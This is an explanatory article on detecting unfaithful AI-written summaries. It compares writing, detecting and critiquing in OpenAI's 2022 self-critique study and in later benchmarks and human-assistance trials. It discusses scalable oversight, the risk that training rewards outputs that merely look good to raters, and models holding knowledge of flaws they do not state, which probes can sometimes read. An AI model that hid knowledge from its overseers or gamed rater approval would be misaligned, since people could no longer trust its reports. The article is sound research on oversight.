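# Detecting unfaithful summaries versus writing faithful ones

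## Faithful summaries, and three tasks: writing, detecting and critiquing

In automatic summarisation, a computer produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise meetings, health records and scientific papers. Most of what they write is faithful to the document, but occasionally a summary contains something the document does not support, in a sentence that reads as well as the rest. Researchers have studied how well models write summaries without such errors and how well they spot the errors in finished summaries. Many models that write decent summaries have done badly at spotting errors, even though it might seem the easier task.

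In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested language models on news sentences with planted errors. One example comes from a story about a television baking contest that moved from the BBC to Channel 4. A judge, Mary Berry, gave loyalty to the BBC as her reason for leaving, and the story included the sentence "Berry also announced she would not remain with the show on Channel 4". A faithful summary would be that Mary Berry is leaving the show out of loyalty to the BBC. The flawed summary, "Berry also announced that he would not be staying on the show", is wrong only in its pronoun.

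A model can play three roles here. As a writer, it receives the story and produces a summary. As a detector, it receives the story and a summary, and answers yes or no on whether the summary contains an error. As a critic, it states what the error is, in this case that "he" should be "she". Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, wrote these tasks as mappings. With Q for the passage and the request, A for the answer and C for the critique, writing is Q → A, detecting is Q, A → {yes, no}, and critiquing is Q, A → C.

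A model can detect a flawed summary but critique it incorrectly. GPT-4 rejected the flawed Berry sentence and identified the pronoun as the error. Alpaca-13B, a small open model, also rejected the sentence, but claimed that the article never mentions Berry's announcement, which it does. The two models score equally well if only their verdicts are counted.

### Faithfulness, truth and coverage

A summary is faithful when the source supports every statement in it, whether or not the statement is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted paraphrases as faithful, along with anything a reader can infer from the document. They marked any stretch of text without support in the document as "hallucinated", their word for unfaithful.

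Faithfulness is different from truth. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added the year 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because it isn't in the article. If a newspaper gets a fact wrong, a faithful summary repeats the mistake.

The distinction between unfaithful and false matters more when the writer knows more. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. For each of four systems, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained unfaithful text, as did 77% of the summary sentences that BBC journalists had written. The journalists knew things that the rest of the article left out. The systems mostly lacked such knowledge, and over 90% of the material they added from outside the document was false. For the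 models of 2020, "unfaithful" therefore meant nearly the same as "false". But the system with the most general pretraining also produced the largest share of summaries that were unfaithful and true, and today's models are trained on far more text. Statements that only outside knowledge supports have become a source of dispute.

Coverage is how much of the important information a summary includes. A summary of the baking story that reports Berry's departure but not the change of channel is faithful, yet it misses the main news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters score coverage separately from accuracy, which is how far a summary's statements appear in the original. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, since, as Maynez and colleagues point out, the first sentence of a document is always a faithful summary.

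Experiments differ in which flaws they count. Saunders and colleagues asked whether a summary had any flaw, and most of the critiques their models wrote concerned coverage. In one example, the summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, asked only about statements inconsistent with the source. A model could be good at noticing omissions and poor at noticing a swapped pronoun, so results on one question can't be assumed to hold for the other.

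### Why AI safety researchers compare the tasks

The interest comes from how developers train models. People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method requires people to recognise a good answer, but not to produce one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written largely at DeepMind, states the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" here means needing less labour or fewer insights, or being less difficult in the formal sense used in complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can supervise systems that do things they could not do themselves, but if it fails, training rewards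 outputs that look good to the rater, whether or not they are good.

Leike and colleagues also named an exception for tasks with a bare yes-or-no outcome, where judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Detecting unfaithful summaries is such a task. Someone told "this summary contains an error" has to go back to the source to know whether to believe it. On their account, judging becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. That seems right for the Berry sentence, where a reader can confirm the wrong pronoun in seconds, but less so for the complaint that a source nowhere mentions some fact, because confirming that means reading the whole source.

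Summarisation was an early realistic test of training on human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, chose it because they thought measuring a summary's quality well required people. They collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained models on them. Raters preferred the summaries from one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate people. They described the invented facts in such summaries as low-risk and easy to spot, but expected later systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

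Summarization is also useful to study because it gets harder to supervise as the source gets longer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), also from OpenAI, concerns tasks that people struggle to evaluate because they take too much time or expertise, and gives the example of summarizing an entire sub-field of science. A paragraph about a baking show is much easier to evaluate. So are most of the texts in Saunders and colleagues' study, where people needed at most about ten minutes per summary, which the paper lists among the study's limitations. Experiments on short texts can show whether models detect errors that people can verify, but they provide little direct evidence about the hard-to-evaluate tasks that worry safety researchers most.

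Before measuring anything, Saunders and colleagues expected that detecting a wrong answer would be no harder than writing a good one, just as some mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They also expected that saying what is wrong would be no easier than detecting that something is. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance, but would struggle to explain why a given photograph of a cat is not a photograph of a dog. The researchers had no firm expectation about whether writing or critiquing would be harder. Faulting a poor plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone may smile well for the camera and be unable to say why another smile looks false. OpenAI's 2022 study measured all three tasks on the same summaries. The relation between detecting and critiquing matters for oversight because if a model can tell that a summary is flawed but cannot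 say how, its human supervisor has nothing to check.

### Detectors before large language models

The standard scores for summaries used to count the words and phrases a summary shared with a human-written reference. Such scores are barely affected by subtle errors. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example of two sentences about writing a paper in Vancouver that have opposite meanings but differ only in the word "not".

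Textual entailment offered a better way to check summaries. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers used the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts scored 52%, when guessing would score 50%. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to length, because the classifiers had been trained on single sentences but were now given whole documents. In one example, the classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a document implied a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

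To fix this, they paired every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the document and kept the best match for each summary sentence. In the same example, the best matches scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stands out. The simpler version of the method then averages these scores, giving 0.67. A version that learns how to combine the scores reached 74.4% over six datasets. Averaging can hide an unsupported sentence in a longer summary, though. If the same sentence appears with nine good ones that each score 0.98, the average is 0.89, which looks fine.

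Other detectors use questions. The system of Wang and colleagues generates questions from the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and compares the answers. One summary of a rugby report credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try, the system answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source. Such mismatches show readers what went wrong, which is why the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) rates question-based methods as easier to interpret than entailment, but more computationally demanding.

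Question-based methods were also less dependable than the rugby example suggests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on news summaries that stay close to the source's wording, but only 0.17 on the freer BBC summaries. Maynez and colleagues tested their own question-based method on BBC articles and found a correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.43 for entailment. One problem is that the generated question may not test the part of the summary that is wrong. A system in their study wrote that a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine, but the generated question was what type of mine it was, and the answer "coal" matched.

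Such detectors are still used because they are small and need little compute. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran an entailment detector on a laptop, on summaries into which ChatGPT had written plausible errors. They measured how often the detector ranked an unfaithful summary as more suspect than a faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.567 when given only the first 800 characters of each source. It scored 0.683 when it processed the whole source in pieces, as *SummaC* does, which is a real improvement but still far too low to rely on.

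### Balanced accuracy

The plain share of correct verdicts is a poor score for detectors, because it depends on how many of the test summaries happen to be faithful. In the six datasets of *SummaC* that proportion runs from 6% to 91%. Laban and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which has become the usual measure:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

TP is the number of faithful summaries that the detector judges faithful, and FN is the number of faithful summaries it judges unfaithful. TN is the number of unfaithful summaries it judges unfaithful, and FP is the number of unfaithful summaries it judges faithful. The first fraction is the share of faithful summaries judged correctly, the second is the share of unfaithful summaries judged correctly, and the score is their average.

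In SummEdits, the benchmark that Laban and colleagues built in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, about 37% of the summaries are consistent with their source. Out of 1,000 such summaries, 370 would be consistent and 630 inconsistent. A detector that always answers "inconsistent" would get 630 right, for a plain accuracy of 63%, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0/370 + 630/630), or 50%. Always answering "consistent" also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, as does tossing a coin, on average. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 55% is therefore only slightly better than chance.

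Other scores can make a useless detector look good. F1, a common one, combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. In Faujdar and Kadvani's test, a word-similarity method called BERTScore had the best F1 of the five methods on summaries, 0.658, because it called nearly everything unfaithful. Its accuracy was 49% on a set with roughly equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries.

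Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it weights faithful and unfaithful summaries equally, however common each is in use. Suppose a detector judges 80% of each kind correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 summaries it checks are unfaithful. It would catch 40 of those 50 but also wrongly flag 190 of the 950 faithful ones, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct.

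## OpenAI's 2022 measurement of all three tasks on the same summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues published the first measurement of writing, detecting and critiquing on the same summaries. The three abilities are hard to compare directly because a yes-or-no verdict is right or wrong, while the quality of a summary is a matter of degree. The researchers therefore had both the detector and the critic choose the better of two summaries by the same writer, and measured how much better the chosen summary was than one picked at random. Their models chose better with the detector than with critiques, by about the same margin for the strongest model as for the weakest.

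### The summaries and the models

The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a text on request, as in "Summarize the story's setting". Hired labellers wrote over 6,000 requests, each with a summary, for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They avoided topics for which a keyword search would be enough. They typically also included a topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the correct summary is empty.

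The labellers worked in three rounds. They first wrote summaries, 6,235 of which were used to train a model. They then criticised summaries the model had written, grading each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. Any summary that received a critique counted as flawed, so this round supplied training examples for both the critic (15,277) and the detector (31,279). Finally, the labellers judged whether model-written critiques were helpful, meaning that they pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. This round supplied another 41,724 examples.

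OpenAI trained a single model on all these tasks together. With separate models, the detector might outperform the critic only because it was the more capable model. Joint training removes that explanation, since whatever the model learns from writing summaries or detecting errors is also available to it when it writes critiques.

The researchers repeated the exercise with five pretrained models. These had different pretraining data, which made their sizes a poor guide to their abilities, so the researchers ranked them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the human-written examples after training on the tasks. All five learned only by imitating people, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already used on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

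In one randomly chosen sample from the largest model, the writer was asked what a news article said about measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. Its answer mentioned the arrival of a Navy medical ship and added that the city was using the ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, which the article doesn't say. The detector put the chance of a flaw at 88%. The critic produced eight different critiques, and a labeller accepted six of them. Most of the six were about irrelevant material, and only one identified the unfaithful statement.

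### Choosing the better of two summaries

Saunders and colleagues defined three scores. Each is the average quality of the summaries that a procedure yields:

- G: draw one summary from the writer.
- D: draw two summaries for the same request, and keep the one that the detector considers less likely to be flawed.
- C: draw two summaries, have the model write one critique of each, have a person rate the critiques, and keep the summary with the less severe flaw. If the person rejects a critique, it counts as the least severe.

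Suppose one summary is criticized for placing the story in a medieval kingdom when it is set in a video game, and the other for misspelling a name. If the person accepts both critiques and rates the misspelling as less severe, C keeps the summary with the misspelling. D would only compare the detector's scores for the two summaries, without a critique or a person.

The writing–detecting gap, D − G, is the improvement from using the detector. C − G, which the paper calls the GC gap, is the improvement from using critiques. The critique–detection gap, D − C, is positive if the model chooses better by scoring summaries than by critiquing them.

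The researchers had two main reasons for preferring best-of-two to plain accuracy. One was that the quality of the summaries varied widely between the models that wrote them. Labellers found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of flaws, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. All the detectors had learned from the same dataset, so a detector's accuracy would depend partly on how closely the proportion of flawed summaries in that dataset matched the proportion in the summaries it was judging. Best-of-two avoids this problem because the detector only has to rank one summary above the other.

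The other reason is that some requests are harder than others. A detector could flag every summary on a difficult topic and pass every summary on an easy one, without noticing a single flaw. If the difficult topics did produce more flawed summaries, it would still get respectable accuracy, and even balanced accuracy. But it would be useless for choosing between two summaries on the same topic, which is what a developer needs when using a detector to improve a writer. Best-of-two tests this ability, so it gives an idea of how well a detector or critic would work as a training signal before any training is done.

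### Why a perfect chooser wins only 75% of the time

Labellers rated the quality of the chosen summaries from 1 to 7, marked whether each had any flaw, and compared them with ordinary summaries from the same writer. The comparison gives a win rate, which is the easiest of these measures to compare across models because G is always 50%.

The highest possible win rate is 75%, because the opponent is one of the two summaries that the chooser had to pick from. Half the time the chosen summary and the opponent are the same text, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time they are different, and a perfect chooser always wins:

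win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%

With N summaries to choose from, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1 − 1/(2N). If the opponent were instead a new third summary, the ceiling for best-of-two would be two in three, because the third summary would be the best of the three a third of the time.

The useful part of the scale therefore runs only from 50%, for random choice, to 75%. If a detector picks the better summary with probability q, its win rate is ¼ + q/2, so a win rate of 60% means it picked the better summary 70% of the time. In practice the maximum is below 75%, because labellers judged some pairs to be equally good, and choosing between them can't raise the win rate.

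### The results on summaries

Saunders and colleagues found that choosing a summary with the detector or with critiques consistently gave better summaries than choosing one at random, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Both advantages may have grown slightly with scale. It wasn't obvious that they would grow, because a stronger model is a better detector but also writes summaries whose flaws are harder to find.

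However, any detector that ranks summaries better than chance will produce a positive gap, even if it misses most flaws. The result means that these models could improve their output by checking it, but not that they can reliably tell whether a given summary is sound.

The detector also chose better than the critiques did. Larger models wrote critiques that people found more helpful, but this critique–detection gap showed no trend across the five models. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concluded that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate", and called reducing the gap an important priority. If the gap had shrunk with scale, developers could have hoped that future models would explain whatever they detected.

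C uses a single critique of each summary, so the critic may have been unlucky. In the coronavirus sample, only one of the eight critiques identified the unfaithful sentence. The researchers tried several variants that gave the critic more attempts or removed the person. Some variants use the model's helpfulness score, its estimate of whether a person would accept a critique.

| Variant | Critiques of each summary | What decides between the summaries | Result |
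|---|---|---|---|
| C | One | A person's rating of the critique | Worse than the detector |
| C₈ | Eight, from which the helpfulness score selects one | A person's rating of the selected critique | Better than C |
| C_h8 | Eight | A person's rating of the most severe valid critique | Better than C₈, but apparently still worse than the detector |
| C_m | One | The helpfulness score | About as good as C |
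| C_m8 | Eight, from which the helpfulness score selects one | The helpfulness score | No clear gain over C_m |

Bad luck with the single critique therefore explains some of the gap but apparently not all of it, because the choice still seemed worse than the detector's even when a person read eight critiques of each summary.

Choosing from four summaries was consistently better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four. The measurements were noisy, so the drop may not be real. If it is, selecting more strongly for summaries with no serious critique eventually starts to favour those whose flaws the critic misses.

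### Addition, logic and reading comprehension

The researchers also ran the measurement on synthetic tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and correct it. In another, 3-SAT, the model assigned true or false to variables to satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and a critique had to name an unsatisfied clause. A third used multiple-choice questions about a passage from the RACE dataset, and a critique had to say which answer was wrong and give the right one.

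The critique–detection gap was positive for 3-SAT, as it was for summaries, but negative for addition, reading comprehension and sorting words alphabetically. As models got larger, the gap may have shrunk in most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew in reading comprehension.

A negative gap seems odd because it means that the model is better at saying what is wrong with an answer than at telling that something is wrong. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the cause was their definition of C, which lets the critic use a checker that the detector doesn't have. Suppose the model has answered the sum 505,579 + 900,050 twice, once correctly with 1,405,629 and once with 1,505,629, and is unsure about the same digit in both. As a detector, it gives both answers the same score, so it can only choose between them at random. As a critic, it can claim that the digit is wrong in each answer. The checker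 accepts the claim only for the wrong answer, so C picks the right one even though the model couldn't tell which it was.

For summaries, a person does the checker's job, so C has some of the same advantage. The detector still did better, which makes the positive gap on summaries more impressive than it would be if C had no such advantage. The researchers expected the advantage to fade in larger models, because judging whether a critique is valid is a fairly simple task that a large model should learn to do. The critiques worked about as well without the person (C_m), which is consistent with that expectation.

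### Other explanations for the gap

A detector can choose better than chance without noticing any particular flaw, so its success does not show that the model noticed flaws and failed to mention them. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to draw more critiques. Models wrote the summaries in this test, but they had learned by imitating the labellers, so traces of individual style could well have survived. Length could also be a clue, because most critiques in the study concerned missing information and a short summary is likely to have left something out.

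This can't happen in the same way with addition or 3-SAT, where no labeller wrote the answers. The researchers therefore expected the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks. If they are right, part of the gap on summaries doesn't come from hidden knowledge of flaws, and training in critique would not close that part.

The study also had no objective standard for a good summary. The same pool of labellers supplied the detector's training data and judged the results, and they agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing two answers. They also missed flaws, since people shown model-written critiques found flaws in summaries that others had approved.

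Random mistakes by labellers would push the win rates for both D and C towards 50%. Systematic mistakes are more worrying because they could favour the detector, though nobody knows how often this happened. If labellers routinely overlook wrong dates, a detector trained on their verdicts learns to ignore dates too, without lowering its win rate. A critique that points out a wrong date may convince the person rating it, so that C rejects the summary. But the labeller who later compares the summaries sees nothing wrong with the rejected one, so C gets no credit for being right.

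### Later measurements

Researchers have since measured parts of the same comparison on newer models, sometimes with different results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested several open and commercial models and found that they were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at producing an answer. This nearly amounts to finding that the writing–detecting gap is often zero. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's detectors had trained on over 31,000 examples of the judgement they had to make.

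*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the gain a model gets from checking its own output, relative to the room for improvement, can grow steadily with pretraining compute, but only with some checking methods. It also reported that when one model checks another's output, the gain increases with the checker's ability and decreases with the writer's. The gain measured on one pair of models is therefore weak evidence of the gain for a different pair.

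Both of these studies concern language models in general. For summaries, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-4's writing with its ability to pick out the correct summary of a BBC article. GPT-4 was right 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of other articles, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly false, although people remained accurate. However, the test was biased against GPT-4. The researchers made the subtly false options by changing up to two names or other details in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version, so GPT-4 had to choose a journalist's sentence over its own. Maynez and colleagues had found that most such journalists' sentences contain unsupported material, which may have given GPT-4 a fair reason to reject some of them. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, both summaries always came from the same writer.

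*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) is one of the closest later tests, because it used the same model as a writer and as a detector on topic-based summaries. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the main topics of city council meetings, 4.4% of its sentences contained errors. When it had to detect errors in such sentences, written by five different models, its balanced accuracy was 56%, not far above guessing. The two figures aren't on a common scale, so the difference between them is meaningless, even though the model looks much better as a writer than as a detector. Best-of-two was designed to solve this problem.

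*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found a correlation of 0.71 between how well models summarise and how well they evaluate summaries. Better writers therefore tend to be better detectors, but the correlation doesn't show which task models do better, since it would be just as high if every model detected far worse than it wrote.

The most informative later results suggest that the critique–detection gap has narrowed for unfaithful statements. In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sentences from the TofuEval summaries and compared the models' reasoning with the errors that human annotators had described. On unfaithful sentences, GPT-4o identified the annotator's error 54% of the time, named a different error 7% of the time, and found nothing wrong 39% of the time. So when it objected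 to an unfaithful sentence, it gave the annotator's reason about 88% of the time. Claude's figures were almost the same. Both models failed mostly by missing errors rather than by explaining them wrongly.

That isn't a repeat of the 2022 result, because GPT-4o itself judged whether the explanations matched, other models wrote the summaries, and nobody used the critiques to choose between summaries. Wan and colleagues also counted only unfaithful sentences, while OpenAI's labellers mostly complained about omissions. Explaining why a date is wrong may be easier than explaining why a summary feels incomplete.

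Researchers have meanwhile looked for knowledge that models don't express in the models' internal activity. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict expert ratings from a model's internal activity just before it gives its own rating. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the models' stated ratings did. On consistency with the source, the criterion closest to faithfulness, this was true for Qwen but not for Gemma. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance, Qwen's probe scored 0.69 and its stated ratings 0.53, while Gemma's probe scored 0.56 and its stated ratings 0.64.

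The probes learned from 1,280 expert-rated summaries, which the models giving the ratings did not have. They are also open to the same doubt as OpenAI's detectors. The same 16 systems wrote the summaries in both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by recognising which system wrote a summary, without detecting what was wrong with it.

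## Do model-written critiques help people judge summaries?

In a 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find flaws in summaries, and those given critiques from the team's strongest model found about 50% more than those without. In later trials, model suggestions also exposed errors that people overlooked, but people often accepted false suggestions too. Pointing readers to the relevant part of the source has mostly worked better.

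### OpenAI's assistance experiment

The labellers had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, reading only as much of the source as they needed. They worked alone in half of the conditions, and in the other half they saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it, though they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

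The researchers chose texts of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, longer than those the model had trained on, because they expected help to make more difference with longer texts. Each request came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote an honest one and a misleading one, whose flaw was meant to be hard to spot. Each summary was judged with and without help, and a different labeller handled each of the six conditions, so nobody saw the same text twice.

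Labellers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, compared with 78% for labellers who were given model-written critiques. With critiques, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These ratings were noisy. In one sample, a misleading summary said that soldiers had come to take a girl's mother, when in the story they came for her father. A labeller who had critiques marked this as a critical error but still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

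Model critiques did not slow the labellers much, apart from about an extra minute associated with each additional critique. In an earlier trial, labellers working alone wrote 0.74 critiques per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four model critiques they wrote 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they wrote 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

The largest increases were in minor complaints and in complaints about missing content, which made up most of the model's critiques. Labellers with help also reported more false statements, but the increase was modest. The jump from 54% to 78% is therefore much stronger evidence about omissions and small faults than about unfaithful statements.

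### Why the researchers planted flaws

Labellers who saw critiques may have noticed real flaws, or they may have accepted complaints that only sounded right. The figures for the model's own summaries can't show which, because nobody had an independent record of those summaries' flaws against which to check the critiques.

Each labeller who wrote a misleading summary also recorded the flaw they had planted, and later checked whether the other labellers had found it. One text described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest summary mentioned preventing offences "by the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading one changed the police service to "the judges". The labeller working without model critiques complained twice about missing duties but did not mention the judges. The labeller who had critiques to draw on adopted one that pointed out the error.

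Overall, labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time when given up to eight critiques and 27% of the time without them, each figure with a standard error of five points. That is a large improvement, but labellers with critiques still missed more than half of the flaws. Some of the planted flaws were omissions, so even this result isn't purely about faithfulness.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques written with help and 73% of those written without, so the extra critiques that people wrote with help were about as sound as the rest. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

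An extra false complaint does little damage when a summary is known to be flawed, because "flawed" is still the right verdict. But it could turn a correct verdict on a faithful summary into a wrong one. Testing on summaries with planted flaws could not measure how often that happened.

### Comparisons, quotes and debate

Before asking people to find flaws, the researchers tested whether critiques helped them choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined choice of five unaided people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly more accurate. Model-written ones made labellers faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment. This is disappointing for training, because reward models usually learn from comparisons of this kind.

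They also retrained the model to support each critique with quotes, which the interface highlighted when a labeller clicked on the critique. The quotes saved a little under a minute per summary but did not help labellers find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest runs of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

Another experiment tested a short form of debate, a proposed training method in which models argue against each other's answers. This form has two steps: one model writes a summary and another criticises it. A judge then accepts the summary only if the critique fails. Saunders and colleagues simulated the judge with the model's scores for how helpful the critiques were. They took pairs of honest and misleading summaries, drew several critiques of each summary, and used the highest score as a measure of how bad the summary was.

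This method picked out the honest summary more often as the number of critiques grew, but its accuracy levelled off below the direct detector's. One likely reason is that the score measures whether a critique is valid, not how serious the flaw is. A correct complaint about spelling may score as highly as one that the soldiers took the wrong parent. The researchers also thought debate would help more on tasks where people make systematic mistakes. On these short texts, the labellers' mistakes may have come mostly from carelessness, and such mistakes average out over thousands of training examples.

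### Using critiques to revise summaries

A model can also rewrite a summary to fix the flaw a critique points out. Saunders and colleagues compared this with asking the model to improve the summary without a critique. In both cases, the revision replaced the original only if the detector scored it higher.

For the larger models, people preferred both direct and critique-based revisions to the original summaries, but the small models gained almost nothing. Critiques gave better results than direct revision only when the model generated several and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. A simpler method, writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the detector scored highest, took roughly as much computation and worked about as well. Generating eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked even better. The results were noisy, but they give little reason to think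 that critiques improve a summary more than extra samples and a detector would.

### Suggested errors in story summaries

The trial closest to OpenAI's came two years later in *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), which collected 96 summaries by GPT and Claude models of short stories from Reddit. Three freelance workers checked the summaries sentence by sentence without help. Three others read several possible errors suggested by GPT-4 and had to write why they agreed or disagreed with each before giving a verdict.

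The researchers also checked every summary themselves. They removed the false errors that GPT-4 had persuaded workers to accept, then combined the remaining errors from all three groups. This left 60 unfaithful summaries, 40 of them "hard" because at least one group had missed the problem. Workers with help caught 75% of the hard ones, compared with 37.5% for workers without help. For example, only the workers with help caught a summary that said the man who turned a woman down also insulted her. In the story, his husband insults her.

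The workers with help also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. In one story, a curse on the narrator's father also affects the narrator. GPT-4 wrongly flagged a summary for describing her as a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed with the criticism. The prompt required GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency even if there was none, so faithful summaries came with false complaints. OpenAI's model also had to criticise every summary, however good.

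The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful whenever the unaided workers had flagged it, so by definition those workers could not reject a faithful summary. This makes the comparison unfair to the workers with help and partly explains the unaided workers' lead in balanced accuracy, 79% to 71%.

Subbiah and colleagues tried other kinds of help on 33 of the summaries, of which 8 were faithful and 15 had hard errors. In this test, workers without help gave one verdict on each summary as a whole.

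| Help given to workers | Balanced accuracy | Hard cases caught (of 15) | Faithful summaries accepted (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 5 | 8 |
| One critique by Claude | 49.2% | 2 | 5 |
| One possible error from GPT-4, with arguments for and against | 63.3% | 10 | 5 |
| Several possible errors from GPT-4 | 85.8% | 11 | 7 |

Workers given a single critique from Claude did no better than guessing. The sample critique in the paper correctly identifies one error, then concludes that the summary is otherwise consistent with the story. This gives workers little reason to look for others, which may be why this group caught so few hard cases.

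The sample is very small, though, so a single verdict on a faithful summary moves the score by six points. The 85.8% score for several suggestions is especially doubtful because errors found by that method helped define the right answers. On the remaining 63 summaries, the method scored only 66%.

### Showing people where to look

A tool can show the reader which part of the source to check instead of saying what is wrong with the summary. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a benchmark of unfaithful summaries, reports that finding the relevant evidence took annotators more time than anything else, and it used software to highlight that evidence automatically.

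In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links between GPT-4's summaries of patients' medical notes and the notes themselves. Pointing at a phrase in a summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained errors GPT-4 had made. They answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them, and the links cut the time they took from 2.9 minutes to 1.8.

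The questions were designed to depend on the errors, so the 12.5% accuracy doesn't mean that readers of medical summaries are usually misled. More worrying, people were about equally confident with and without the links, so readers who got seven out of eight questions wrong didn't realize they were doing badly.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly compares evidence with explanations. In the study, 162 people checked answers that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. Some answers were single details, such as where a study took place, and others were short summaries of a study's findings. On average, 30% were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had only a model's explanation.

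We can use these figures to estimate the share of errors each group caught. If a group accepted a share m of the wrong answers, it caught a share 1 − m of the errors, and its accuracy minus its acceptance rate equals 0.3 × (1 − 2m).

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
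| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The explanations were faster to use, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read the explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their accuracy stayed comparable because they also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which were more common. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving equal weight to performance on correct and wrong answers. On answers that were lists or summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article.

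Part of the effect comes from how Irons and colleagues set up the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer. Most of the explanations were therefore arguments for the answer, though some were arguments against a wrong one. OpenAI's critiques were arguments against the summaries. People miss errors when they trust a supporting argument too much, and they reject good summaries when they trust a critique too much, as the workers in *STORYSUMM* did.

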